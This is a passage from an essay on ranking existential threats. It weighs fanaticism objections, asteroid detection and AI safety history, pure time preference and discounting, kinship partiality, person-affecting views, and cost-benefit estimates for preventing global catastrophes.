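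One reply is that the probabilities in the real cases are not tiny. The objection concerns the chance that a given piece of work prevents a catastrophe, which is far smaller than the chance that the catastrophe happens. Ord's estimates of the chance that it happens in the next hundred years, which Holt reports, are 1 in 10 for an AI catastrophe and 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending. They compare this with the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, which is about one in a million, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet against that risk.

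The reply works for a large AI programme if Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is roughly right, but it fails for a single donor. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. The nearest everyday case they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which may reduce the risk of death by 1 in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about what society should choose over our intuitions about very small probabilities. A hundred thousand such donors would together provide the $1 billion, and it would be odd if each were making a mistake while the group was acting sensibly.

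The reply also fails for asteroids, the best-measured threat, even when a whole society is paying. On the paper's figures, the remaining chance that an asteroid over 10 km wide hits the Earth in the next hundred years is 1 in 150 million. Such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and finding the asteroid beforehand would reduce that chance from 1% to 0.95%. The complete search, at up to $1.2 billion, therefore has a 1 in 300 billion chance of saving humanity. The reply does work for AI, but the probability of that threat comes from expert judgement.

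Bostrom has an argument that could raise some of these probabilities. When an analysis gives a very low risk, most of the real risk may lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts a danger at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the danger is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000. This is a good reason not to dismiss a speculative threat because of one reassuring calculation. The argument is less helpful for ranking threats, since it applies to any danger someone can describe, and a higher chance of disaster doesn't show that we know how to prevent it.

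Another reply is that every alternative to fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a sequence of gambles, the first of which gives a good outcome for certain. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a far better prize, until the chance is minute and the prize enormous. Anyone who prefers each gamble to the one before must, to be consistent, prefer the last to the first, which is fanaticism. To avoid this, a person has to refuse at some step and so hold that no prize, however large, makes up for a very slight drop in the chance of success, which also looks wrong. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't defeat their case, but they regard it as one of the most likely ways for the case to fail.

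### Asteroids: a threat that early workers could see

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, in 1996. According to Greaves and MacAskill, it had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had found over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide, and its search for those at least 10 km wide had covered more than 99% of the sky.

Later work could not easily have replaced this search. A survey takes years, and an asteroid discovered a few months before impact leaves no time to build anything. The search was also a cheap way to learn whether an expensive response was necessary. Detection accounts for most of the expected cost of asteroid defence, because people would pay for deflection and food stockpiles only in the unlikely event that astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth. The $20 billion deflection system that Greaves and colleagues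 used as an example would cost about 280 times as much as the survey did up to 2012. The survey is therefore a good example of early course setting, and the decision to wait for a target before building a full defence also fits Ord's advice.

The programme has since moved on to smaller objects. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives an estimate of 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide. Astronomers have found fewer than half of them, although Congress told NASA to track such threats in 2005. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, said about 15,000 were still missing, according to Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026). But astronomers have now recorded their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid of any size, according to Todd's *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (2026).

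To find more of the undetected asteroids, NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat, in September 2027. Engineers were still preparing the spacecraft and its sunshade in late October 2026, according to NASA (2026). An asteroid 140 metres wide would devastate a region but leave the rest of humanity alive, so the case for finding asteroids of this size is mostly the ordinary one for preventing disasters, and it would hold even if nobody cared about the far future.

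NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the orbit by 32 minutes, according to the Bulgarian news article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди* ("How to save the Earth from asteroids"). In the same article, the astronomer David Jewitt says that giving the same small push to an asteroid ten times as large would take a thousand such spacecraft. An asteroid 10 km wide is about sixty times as wide as Dimorphos and, at the same density, about 240,000 times as heavy. The test therefore showed that people can move an asteroid of the kind that destroys cities, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop one large enough to threaten humanity. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, says in the Exame article that nobody has a deflection system ready yet.

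Asteroids are a favourable case for early work because their orbits follow known laws, a catalogue from 2012 is still useful in 2026, and an observer can confirm that a particular asteroid will miss. Comets are harder because they often arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. The asteroid case also shows that a good reason to start work does not justify continuing it indefinitely. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on finding the last of the largest asteroids achieves about 1/1,700 of what $100 achieved in the survey up to 2012.

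### AI safety: a threat that early workers had to imagine

AI safety is a harder test, because the people who began it were preparing for machines that nobody had built. By the time Ord wrote in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute had asked 174 experts when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from a group of 100 leading AI researchers. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended devoting more of the next decade to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades.

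The field did grow, though slowly at first. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could cite Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and several policy groups. But the two company teams were small, and Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a strong interest in the subject, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. It is hard to know how much of this growth the early advocates caused, because the dangers of AI would have attracted some attention without them as the technology became more capable.

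The most widely used technical result is probably training from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, published an influential version in 2017, and developers later used the method to train chatbots. It partly solves the problem Russell described, since nobody has to write down the whole objective beforehand. It also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so companies might have developed it soon enough anyway for commercial reasons. This is one way Ord thought early research could lose its value.

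Other work achieved little. MIRI announced at the end of 2020 that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. We would expect failures like this if we are nearsighted about distant threats, but research programmes on near-term subjects also fail, and we can't tell from one failure whether the researchers should have waited.

Course setting is the hardest part to judge. Worry about dangerous AI was one of the motives for founding OpenAI in 2015, and people still disagree about whether the company has made the technology safer or mainly made it arrive sooner. If the main effect was to speed it up, some of the early effort made the problem worse, and Ord's factor of ten for setting a direction would apply to the damage as well.

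These few examples can't confirm or refute his estimate that early research is worth less than a tenth of later research, because nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved by starting ten years later with better knowledge of the systems. The decade he set aside mainly for preparation ended in 2024, and in March 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, only twelve years away. By his own reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into the research itself.

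## Whether a future life counts for less because it is later

None of the arguments so far for putting a nearer threat first depends on a positive rate of pure time preference, ρ. If ρ were positive, a catastrophe in year 100 would be a smaller loss than one in year 10, even if both prevented the same number of equally happy lives.

Frank Ramsey condemned discounting the future merely because it is later in the 1928 paper behind the Ramsey formula. He called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed "the weakness of the imagination". He may have been less sure in private. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, the Cambridge researchers Beard and Kaczmarek quote a passage by Ramsey published posthumously in 1931. He describes his picture of the world as a drawing in perspective, where near things are large and far things small, in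 time as well as in space. He wrote that the world will cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this at compound discount is "almost nothing".

The basic argument for temporal neutrality is that when somebody lives should not affect how much they matter. The philosopher Simon Caney points out that being born later makes nobody less deserving and no need less pressing. Some opponents of utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare, also accept temporal neutrality, although critics sometimes treat it as peculiar to that theory. Caney rejects utilitarianism, and so did John Rawls, who also saw no grounds for pure time preference, as the philosopher Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*.

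In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The delay does not make the wound less bad for the child. He and the economist Tyler Cowen make the same point in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask us to imagine learning at 21 that we must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. A high enough discount rate would imply that her dessert mattered more than our death.

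### One death now against many later

If ρ is 1%, a death next year counts as 1/1.01 of a death now, and a death *t* years from now counts as 1/1.01^*t*. It therefore takes 1.01^*t* deaths *t* years from now to equal one death now, or 1.05^*t* if ρ is 5%.

| Years until the later deaths | Deaths equal to one now, at 1% | Deaths equal to one now, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 131.5 |
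| 500 | 145 | 39 billion |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would be worse than the deaths of eight billion people 500 years from now. A rate of 1% leads to a similar result over a longer period, though it looks harmless over a century. At that rate, one death today would be worse than a billion deaths about 2,100 years from now.

The philosopher John Broome objects that discounting also makes an event's importance depend on who is judging it. Mintz-Woo reports his example comparing Caesar's wars with the world wars. At 1% a year, a Roman of Caesar's time would have had to count the roughly 75 million deaths of the Second World War as less than a fifth of one death in Gaul. We consider that absurd, and Broome adds that the Roman could have known we would. Mintz-Woo replies that the Roman couldn't have known whether the later wars would happen. That is a good reason to allow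 for uncertainty, but not to discount for time itself, because the judgement would be just as absurd if the Roman had been certain the wars would happen.

### Wealth, investment and uncertainty

Much of the appeal of discounting comes from things that usually accompany the passage of time. In his book's appendix on the social discount rate, Parfit took these one at a time and asked whether each supports a discount for time itself or for something else.

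Greater future wealth is the easiest to separate because it already has its own term, η*g*, in the Ramsey formula. Parfit adds that some later people may be no richer than we are, or may be poorer, and a discount for time would shrink their claims too. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that rich people in the future should bear most of the cost of helping their poor contemporaries, just as it would have been unfair to ask the Victorians to pay for relieving poverty today, when there are billionaires. This is a reasonable view about who should pay, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no rich descendants to pay.

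Opportunity cost is the return people give up when they use money one way instead of another. It makes earlier money more valuable because its owner can invest it. If saving a life costs $4,000, the same sum invested at 5% for a century would grow to about $526,000, enough to save 131 people if the price stayed the same. Waiting is then the better choice if each later life has its full weight. Discounting the later lives at 5% as well would make the two options almost exactly equal. Opportunity cost is therefore a reason to compare how many lives each use of the money would save, but not a reason to give later lives less weight.

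Uncertainty is harder to separate from distance in time, because predictions about distant effects are often less reliable. Parfit answered that we should then discount for improbability. A discount for time, he wrote, would make us claim that remote bad consequences are "less important" when we only mean that they are less likely.

Mintz-Woo defends the practice that Parfit criticises. His subject is the simplified models that analysts use to compare policies, and in particular events that the models leave out and that would make the choice of policy irrelevant. He allows a discount for such an event on two conditions. Its probability must not depend on anything in the model, and whatever follows it must be equally good or bad whichever policy people have chosen. For climate policy he suggests three kinds of event:

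- human extinction from a cause other than climate change, with a probability of about 10% by 2100, or 0.1% a year;
- humanity leaving the Earth for other planets, about 1%, or 0.01% a year;
- people staying on Earth but living in some way that the climate doesn't affect, such as under domes, also about 1%, or 0.01% a year.

The total is 0.12% a year, so a benefit in a hundred years would count about 89% as much as the same benefit now. Mintz-Woo calls his estimates tentative, but he denies that the rate misrepresents anybody's moral view. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth £5 beforehand, even though it never pays £5.

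Broome would rather list every possible outcome with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would rank policies the same way, but it would require analysts to put a value on human extinction, which his method lets them avoid. That is an advantage when comparing carbon taxes, but not when a policy is meant to prevent extinction, because the policy's value then depends mainly on how bad extinction would be. Mintz-Woo says himself that he is discounting for probability, so ρ in the strict sense could still be zero.

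### Following people's actual preferences

A democratic government is supposed to do what its citizens want. If most of them would rather save one person now than two people in a century, officials who set ρ, the rate of pure time preference, at zero seem to be replacing the public's moral views with their own. Economists who accept this argument often infer ρ from interest rates, which depend partly on how willing people are to wait.

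Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) distinguishes welfare as a feeling from welfare as getting what one wants. The pain of a visit to the dentist will be just as real if we put it off, so time preference about feelings looks like a mistake. But a basketball fan may want the New York Knicks to win the title in 2022 and care much less about a win in 2030. If welfare is getting what one wants, the date might matter to his welfare, because it is part of what he wants.

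The fan's impatience, however, concerns his own life. Whether he may also put less weight on other people's lives is a separate question, and the people who would be worse off have no vote. Parfit separated whether a government should overrule a majority that cares less about the future from whether that majority is right. Someone who thinks the government should not overrule the majority can still spend her time trying to persuade it.

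Interest rates are also poor evidence of what people think about later generations. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient in their own affairs were, if anything, less inclined to discount the effects of public policy. Using a different measure of impatience, Bechtel and colleagues found no relation between impatience and support for four policies with long-term benefits.

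In the best-known survey on how people value later lives, published in 1994, Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that saved lives now and programmes that saved more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person now was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. These answers correspond to yearly discount rates of about 7.4% and 3.9%, so no constant rate fits both. At 7.4% a year, one life now would be worth about 1,300 lives in 100 years.

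In 2003 Shane Frederick showed how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question. Lloyd reports four of his questions, and the last column below shows what each answer would imply if respondents cared only about the number of lives and their dates.

| What Frederick asked | What respondents answered | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% said they were equally bad | ρ = 0 |
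| How many lives must a programme save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 this year? | Median of 324 | ρ of about 1.2% |
| Save 55 people now and 105 in 25 years, or 100 now and 50 in 25 years? | 54% chose the second | ρ above 0.8% |
| Save 300 people in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose the second | Neither a zero nor a positive ρ |

The median of 324 means that one life now counts as much as 3.2 lives in a century, whereas Cropper and her colleagues found that it counts as much as 45. Caney cites the last answer in the table as evidence against pure time preference, but someone who was neutral about time and cared only about totals would be indifferent, since both programmes save 300 people. Respondents presumably liked the even spread, a preference that is compatible with some discounting.

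Lloyd also questions the first result. People who call two deaths equally bad may still believe that we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. A father who saves his own child before two strangers can agree that two deaths are worse than one. On balance, Lloyd thinks the answers Frederick collected show support for discounting. Frederick was more cautious because of two problems that are hard to remove from a questionnaire. Respondents may doubt that a programme will save anyone in a hundred years, and asking them to trade present lives for future ones may suggest to them that future lives ought to count for less.

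Economists disagree about ρ. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The mean recommended value was 1.1% a year, the median was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. At the median rate, one death now would count as much as about 1.6 deaths a century from now. Lloyd quotes Ord as saying that philosophers are "nearly unanimous" in rejecting a positive rate.

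These results matter to a government that wants to know what voters will accept. They can't show what ρ ought to be, just as a survey of men in 1850 couldn't have shown whether women should vote. But they have some bearing on the philosophical argument, because philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems obvious about particular cases. The same kind of respondent gives answers that imply a ρ of 0% or 1.2% depending on the question, so neither side can claim that common sense clearly supports it.

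### The sacrifice that neutrality seems to demand

The economist Kenneth Arrow asks us to imagine an investment that only the present generation can make. Each unit of consumption that this generation gives up yields a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If ρ, the rate of pure time preference, is zero, the endless series of benefits outweighs the cost, however small each benefit is. The same is true of each further unit, so however much people have already given up, it would be better to give up more. Arrow estimated that neutrality would require us to save at least two thirds of our income, and called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain".

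The two thirds can be derived from the simplest model of economic growth, in which capital earns a fixed return for ever. The best share of income to save is then

share saved = (1 − ρ/*i*) / η

where *i* is the yearly return on capital and η, as in the Ramsey formula, is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at zero and η at 1.5, the share is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If the return is 4%, raising ρ to 1% lowers the share only to a half, which most people would still find intolerable. Leaving ρ at zero and raising η to 3 lowers it to a third. The alarming figure therefore depends on η at least as much as on ρ. Mogensen mentions this way out too, along with different assumptions about technical progress.

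Parfit replied that the argument is really about how much morality can demand. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to people in distant countries, but refuses to give nine tenths, can say that she has done enough without believing that their lives count for less than her neighbours'. If demandingness did justify a discount for distance in time, it would seem to justify one for distance in space as well. Mintz-Woo disputes the comparison because the claims of the far future are many orders of magnitude larger than those of today's poor, whom rich countries could help at modest cost. He may be right about the difference in size, but a limit on how much people must sacrifice would address large demands as well as small ones.

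Arrow's argument is even weaker when we are ranking threats, because it concerns how large the budget should be and has little bearing on how to divide it. A foundation with $10 million to spend makes the same sacrifice whether it spends the money on a threat in year 10 or year 100.

Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, raised a mathematical difficulty in 1960. Suppose one plan gives welfare of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, and another gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Both totals are infinite, and the first plan's lead keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Koopmans showed that anyone who wants to rank all such endless sequences, and accepts a few plausible conditions, has to give earlier welfare more weight. Mintz-Woo reports that Broome draws the opposite lesson and rejects one of the conditions, continuity, which says roughly that tiny changes in a sequence never cause a jump in its ranking. Even someone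 who accepts Koopmans's result needs only a positive discount rate, however small. At a billionth of a per cent a year, a death in a thousand years would count almost exactly as much as one today. The difficulty doesn't arise if humanity's future is finite.

Beard and Kaczmarek try to rebuild Arrow's argument as one about fairness. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. You are in shaft A and can help one person. Miners in B can receive help from people in either shaft, but miners in A can receive it only from people in A. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about the miners in A, so that everyone receives a fair share of help. Time resembles the tunnel because we can help later people, but they can't help us.

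The conclusion about the miners seems right, but it depends on there being other people in shaft B who will help. If you knew they would not, you would have much less reason to stay in A. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they have no answer yet for the case where we become confident that future people will neglect the problem. Their argument is close to Ord's division of labour between generations, which already affects the ranking through *f*, the share of the risk that our work removes. Their argument also gives no reason to neglect the people who would never live because of an extinction, since nobody would be left in shaft B to help.

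Beard and Kaczmarek maintain that a pure time preference would only slightly weaken the case for reducing existential risk. This can't be true at a constant rate of even 1% a year. With ten billion people in each century, or 100 million a year, all future lives together would have a discounted value of 100 million divided by 0.01, which is ten billion lives. Without discounting, the asteroid calculation by Greaves and colleagues put the loss at 100 trillion lives, ten thousand times as much. Beard and Kaczmarek are more convincing when they say that discounting weakens the case for some other long-term projects more. Someone who discounts has little reason to make a distant utopia slightly better, but may still have a strong reason to make sure her grandchildren's generation exists.

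### Partiality towards nearer generations

Few people think it wrong to care more about their own children than about strangers. Mogensen says that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without believing that other people have a lower moral status. He uses this against Caney, whose argument assumes that we can favour people nearer in time only if we think they are more important. The next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, and the one after that includes our grandchildren. If we may care less about each generation as it becomes less closely related to us, the result will look much like a positive ρ, although the discount will depend on kinship rather than on time itself.

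Parfit accepted that people may care more about their own children. He denied that this could support an ordinary discount rate, partly because he thought special relationships were irrelevant when inflicting grave harms. Mogensen finds their irrelevance hard to believe. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but most of us would hesitate if the one were our own child.

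Parfit's other objection is stronger, and Mogensen accepts most of it. We owe our descendants the concern we owe everybody, plus some extra because they are kin. The extra concern can shrink to nothing for distant descendants, but they still matter as much as strangers do, and it would be odd to care less about them than about strangers living now.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a member of the next generation counts as much as ten strangers, and that the extra weight, nine of the ten, halves every generation, or every thirty years. The weights of successive generations are then 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.13, 1.56 and 1.28. The weight falls by about 2% a year between the first and second generations, by 0.7% a year between the fifth and sixth, and by less than 0.02% a year after three hundred years. So a discount based on kinship does not have a constant yearly rate, even if the extra concern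 falls at one, and in this example it can never exceed a factor of ten.

Mogensen uses the comparison with strangers to test proposed rates. A constant 1.5% a year, the figure the economist William Nordhaus used for ρ in his work on climate change, would make one of us count as much as 1,710 descendants living in 500 years. To accept that, we would have to value one of our own above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would take excessive clan loyalty. He finds it plausible that the weight of later lives should never drop below 1/500. With that floor, a large enough future population could still outweigh the present, so kinship doesn't remove Arrow's worry either.

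A discount rate that falls over time can lead us to make plans that later generations will want to reverse. Suppose a life thirty years away has a weight of 0.38 and every life a century or more away has a weight of about 0.2. Today we would rather save 150 people in year 130 than 100 people in year 100. But when year 100 arrives, the 100 people will have full weight, while the 150 will have a weight of 0.38 each, or 57 in total, so the people then alive will want to save the 100 instead. Broome regards such planning as incoherent. Mogensen replies that we require consistency of one person, and that the people alive in year 100 will have different relatives from ours. That seems a fair defence of the attitude, though trustees who set up a fund today for use in year 130 would have good reason to prevent their successors from changing the plan.

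It is doubtful that a government could base its discount rate on kinship. A citizen of a rich country has no closer tie to strangers abroad today than to strangers abroad in 2126, so kinship gives her no reason to favour those alive today. Citizens also have different relatives, so no single rate suits them all. Mogensen's solution is to consider everyone now alive as a group. He describes two mothers, strangers to each other, who can rescue two of three drowning people only by acting jointly. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and someone unrelated to either mother. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the unrelated person, but together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have most reason to favour the next generation, who are collectively our children.

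This argument works best for decisions that the world takes jointly. Mogensen suggests climate agreements and the regulation of dangerous biotechnology or AI. He leaves open who belongs to the "world community now" and whether so loose a group can have reasons at all. A finance ministry choosing a discount rate for its national budget is not acting for that community. Kinship also permits much more partiality than it requires. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheaper one and giving to charity, but they have no duty to do so. An official discount rate would apply this favouritism on behalf of people who might have preferred to waive it.

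Lloyd goes further than Mogensen and argues that nearness in time strengthens the duty to save people in every case, regardless of kinship. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years, and she can disable only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked would disable the first. If that choice reflects a discount rate, the rate need only be about 0.26% a year, far below 5%. Lloyd argues that weak imagination doesn't explain the choice, since both groups of victims are strangers and we can stipulate that life will hardly change in seventy years. But his evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, and respondents might also suspect that somebody will find a way to stop the second missile.

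Lloyd explains the duty by what he calls a region of moral concern, which is all the places and times a person can still affect. Nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light, so the region shrinks as time passes. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town can both still affect most of the next seventy years, but the people of the second town cannot when their missile arrives. He thinks sharing responsibility for those years creates a bond, as friendship does. The theory has the merit of not favouring people nearer in space, because two people we could save at the same future moment have regions of equal size wherever they live.

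Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that this kind of overlap creates any bond. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would share a duty of reparation that later generations would not have, but it seems absurd that this should make them owe more to one another. Lloyd acknowledges that overlap is also hard to measure. If the future is endless, so are the regions, and he has not yet defined how much two of them overlap. If we measured the regions over the next billion years, losing seventy years would make almost no difference.

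Lloyd agrees with Parfit that a constant discount rate is untenable, because one life now would eventually count for more than a billion later ones. He therefore has the weight of future lives level off above zero, and his ranking of existential risk depends on where it levels off. He compares a $3,500 donation that saves one person from malaria with the same sum spent on preventing engineered pandemics, which would add 500 future lives on the most favourable estimate he cites. The malaria donation is better if distant lives have a weight somewhat below 1/500, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible. With Mogensen's floor of 1/500, the two are about equal. On Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate, pandemic spending saves 8,000 times as many lives per dollar as mosquito nets, so the weight would have to be below 1/8,000 for nets to rank first.

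This limited partiality can affect the choice between helping people now and protecting the far future. It matters much less when comparing two existential threats, because nearly all the lives at stake in either case are so distant that they have the same minimum weight.

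## The view that nearness matters because people alive now are at stake

Most of the people whom a catastrophe in year 10 would kill are alive now, whereas almost everyone whom one in year 100 would kill has yet to be born. If only people who already exist count, the later catastrophe is hardly a loss, and the earlier threat ranks above it. Distance matters greatly on this view even if ρ is zero, so that a year of a living person's life has the same weight whenever she lives it, because people die in the meantime.

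### Why someone might count only the living

The moral case comes from person-affecting views, which say that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so failing to create them harms no one. *Ethics of existential risk*, an EA Forum entry, cites the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 work as a defence of such a view. The Global Burden of Disease study, which helps to set priorities in public health, counts the years of good life that people lose by dying early. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer asks whether it should also count the years they lose by never existing, and Narveson would say that it should not.

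*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* points out that if only the present generation counts, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. This is the opposite of what Parfit concluded when he compared the two wars.

But a person-affecting view doesn't by itself make distance matter. Billions of people will be alive in year 100, and dying then would be as bad for them as dying now would be for us. If we count all of them, threat B (a 5% risk in year 100) is still about five times as important as threat A (a 1% risk in year 10). The view gives a different answer only if it excludes those people.

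One version of this view counts only people alive today. But that leaves out the child in Parfit's example who steps on our broken glass in a hundred years, which is hard to accept. Another version counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century there may be hardly anyone who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. This version therefore excludes most of the people in year 100 too.

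The political case avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on denying that future people matter. The argument is that a democratic government spends its citizens' money and should spend it on what they value. Shulman and Thornley take this position in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, even though they are sympathetic to longtermism. They argue that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, who would vote it out. On the political view, unlike Narveson's, a government should do more about the distant future if its citizens come to care more about it.

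### How many life-years today's population would lose

A life table shows how many of 100,000 newborns survive to each age and how many years they live altogether. In the table in *The approach to modeling the value of statistical life using average per capita income* (2023), life expectancy is 70.9 years, so the newborns have about 7.09 million years ahead of them. If everyone died in ten years, they would have lived about 0.99 million of those years and lost the other 6.10 million, or 86%. The same calculation with the 2010 American table in *Computation of life expectancy from incomplete data* (2018) gives 87%.

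Older people would lose a smaller share, because more of them would have died by then anyway. To calculate the loss for everybody, we need the ages of the world's population and their chances of reaching old age. The estimates below use rounded figures and assume no medical progress. They take a population of eight billion, with 32% under 20 and 14% aged 60 or over, and a life expectancy at birth of 73. Of every 100 newborns, 70 reach the age of 70, 47 reach 80, 17 reach 90 and one or two reach 100. The last column shows how the loss would shrink under exponential discounting at 2.5% a year.

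| Year of extinction | Life-years lost by people alive today | Share of the loss in year 0 | Share with a constant 2.5% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 356 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 279 billion | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 149 billion | 42% | 47% |
| 50 | 58 billion | 16% | 29% |
| 70 | 12 billion | 3% | 17% |
| 100 | about 10 million | 0.003% | 8% |

Threat A has a 1% chance of causing the loss in year 10, so the expected loss to people alive now is about 2.8 billion life-years. Threat B has a 5% chance of causing the loss in year 100, so its expected loss to them is about 500,000 life-years. On this view, A is more than 5,000 times as important as B. If B were due in year 50 instead, the two would be almost equally important.

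For the first decade or two the loss declines much as it would under an ordinary discount rate, but then the decline speeds up. The loss falls by about 2.4% a year in the first decade, 5% a year between years 40 and 50, and 9% a year between years 60 and 70. Partiality towards kin also weakens over the generations, but its yearly rate of decline falls over time, and it gives later lives a minimum weight that they don't have here. The figure for year 100 is the least certain in the table because it depends on how many of today's babies live past 100, but B would come far behind A even if that figure were a hundred times as large.

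### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Concern for people alive now is enough to justify substantial spending on near threats. Shulman and Thornley argue this for the United States, using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Taking most of their probabilities from Ord, they put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since the world population is below nine billion and such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion, these figures give an average American at least a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying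 in a car accident.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, proposes a package of measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a system for spotting new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. It estimates that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

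To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million. The calculation then runs:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
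2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes the test on cautious figures, even if children born in the next ten years count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, which leaves a benefit of $517 billion. With the figures they think more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

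The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest estimate. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the decade's risk. That is a small reduction for $400 billion, but nobody has measured how any part of the package affects the risk of an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones.

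The pandemic measures have firmer support. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the measures cost, so they would be worth funding even if pandemics never got worse than COVID-19.

### How much income to spend against AI risk

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) builds on this observation to model what share of income people should spend on making AI safer, assuming that somebody will build it. He had earlier studied how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth from AI.

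In the model, AI may kill everyone on a single date. Until then, people who care only about themselves choose each year how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering the risk. In the main case, the date is ten years away and the risk is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to raise spending until the last dollar is worth as much in added expected life as it would be in consumption. That happens at 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

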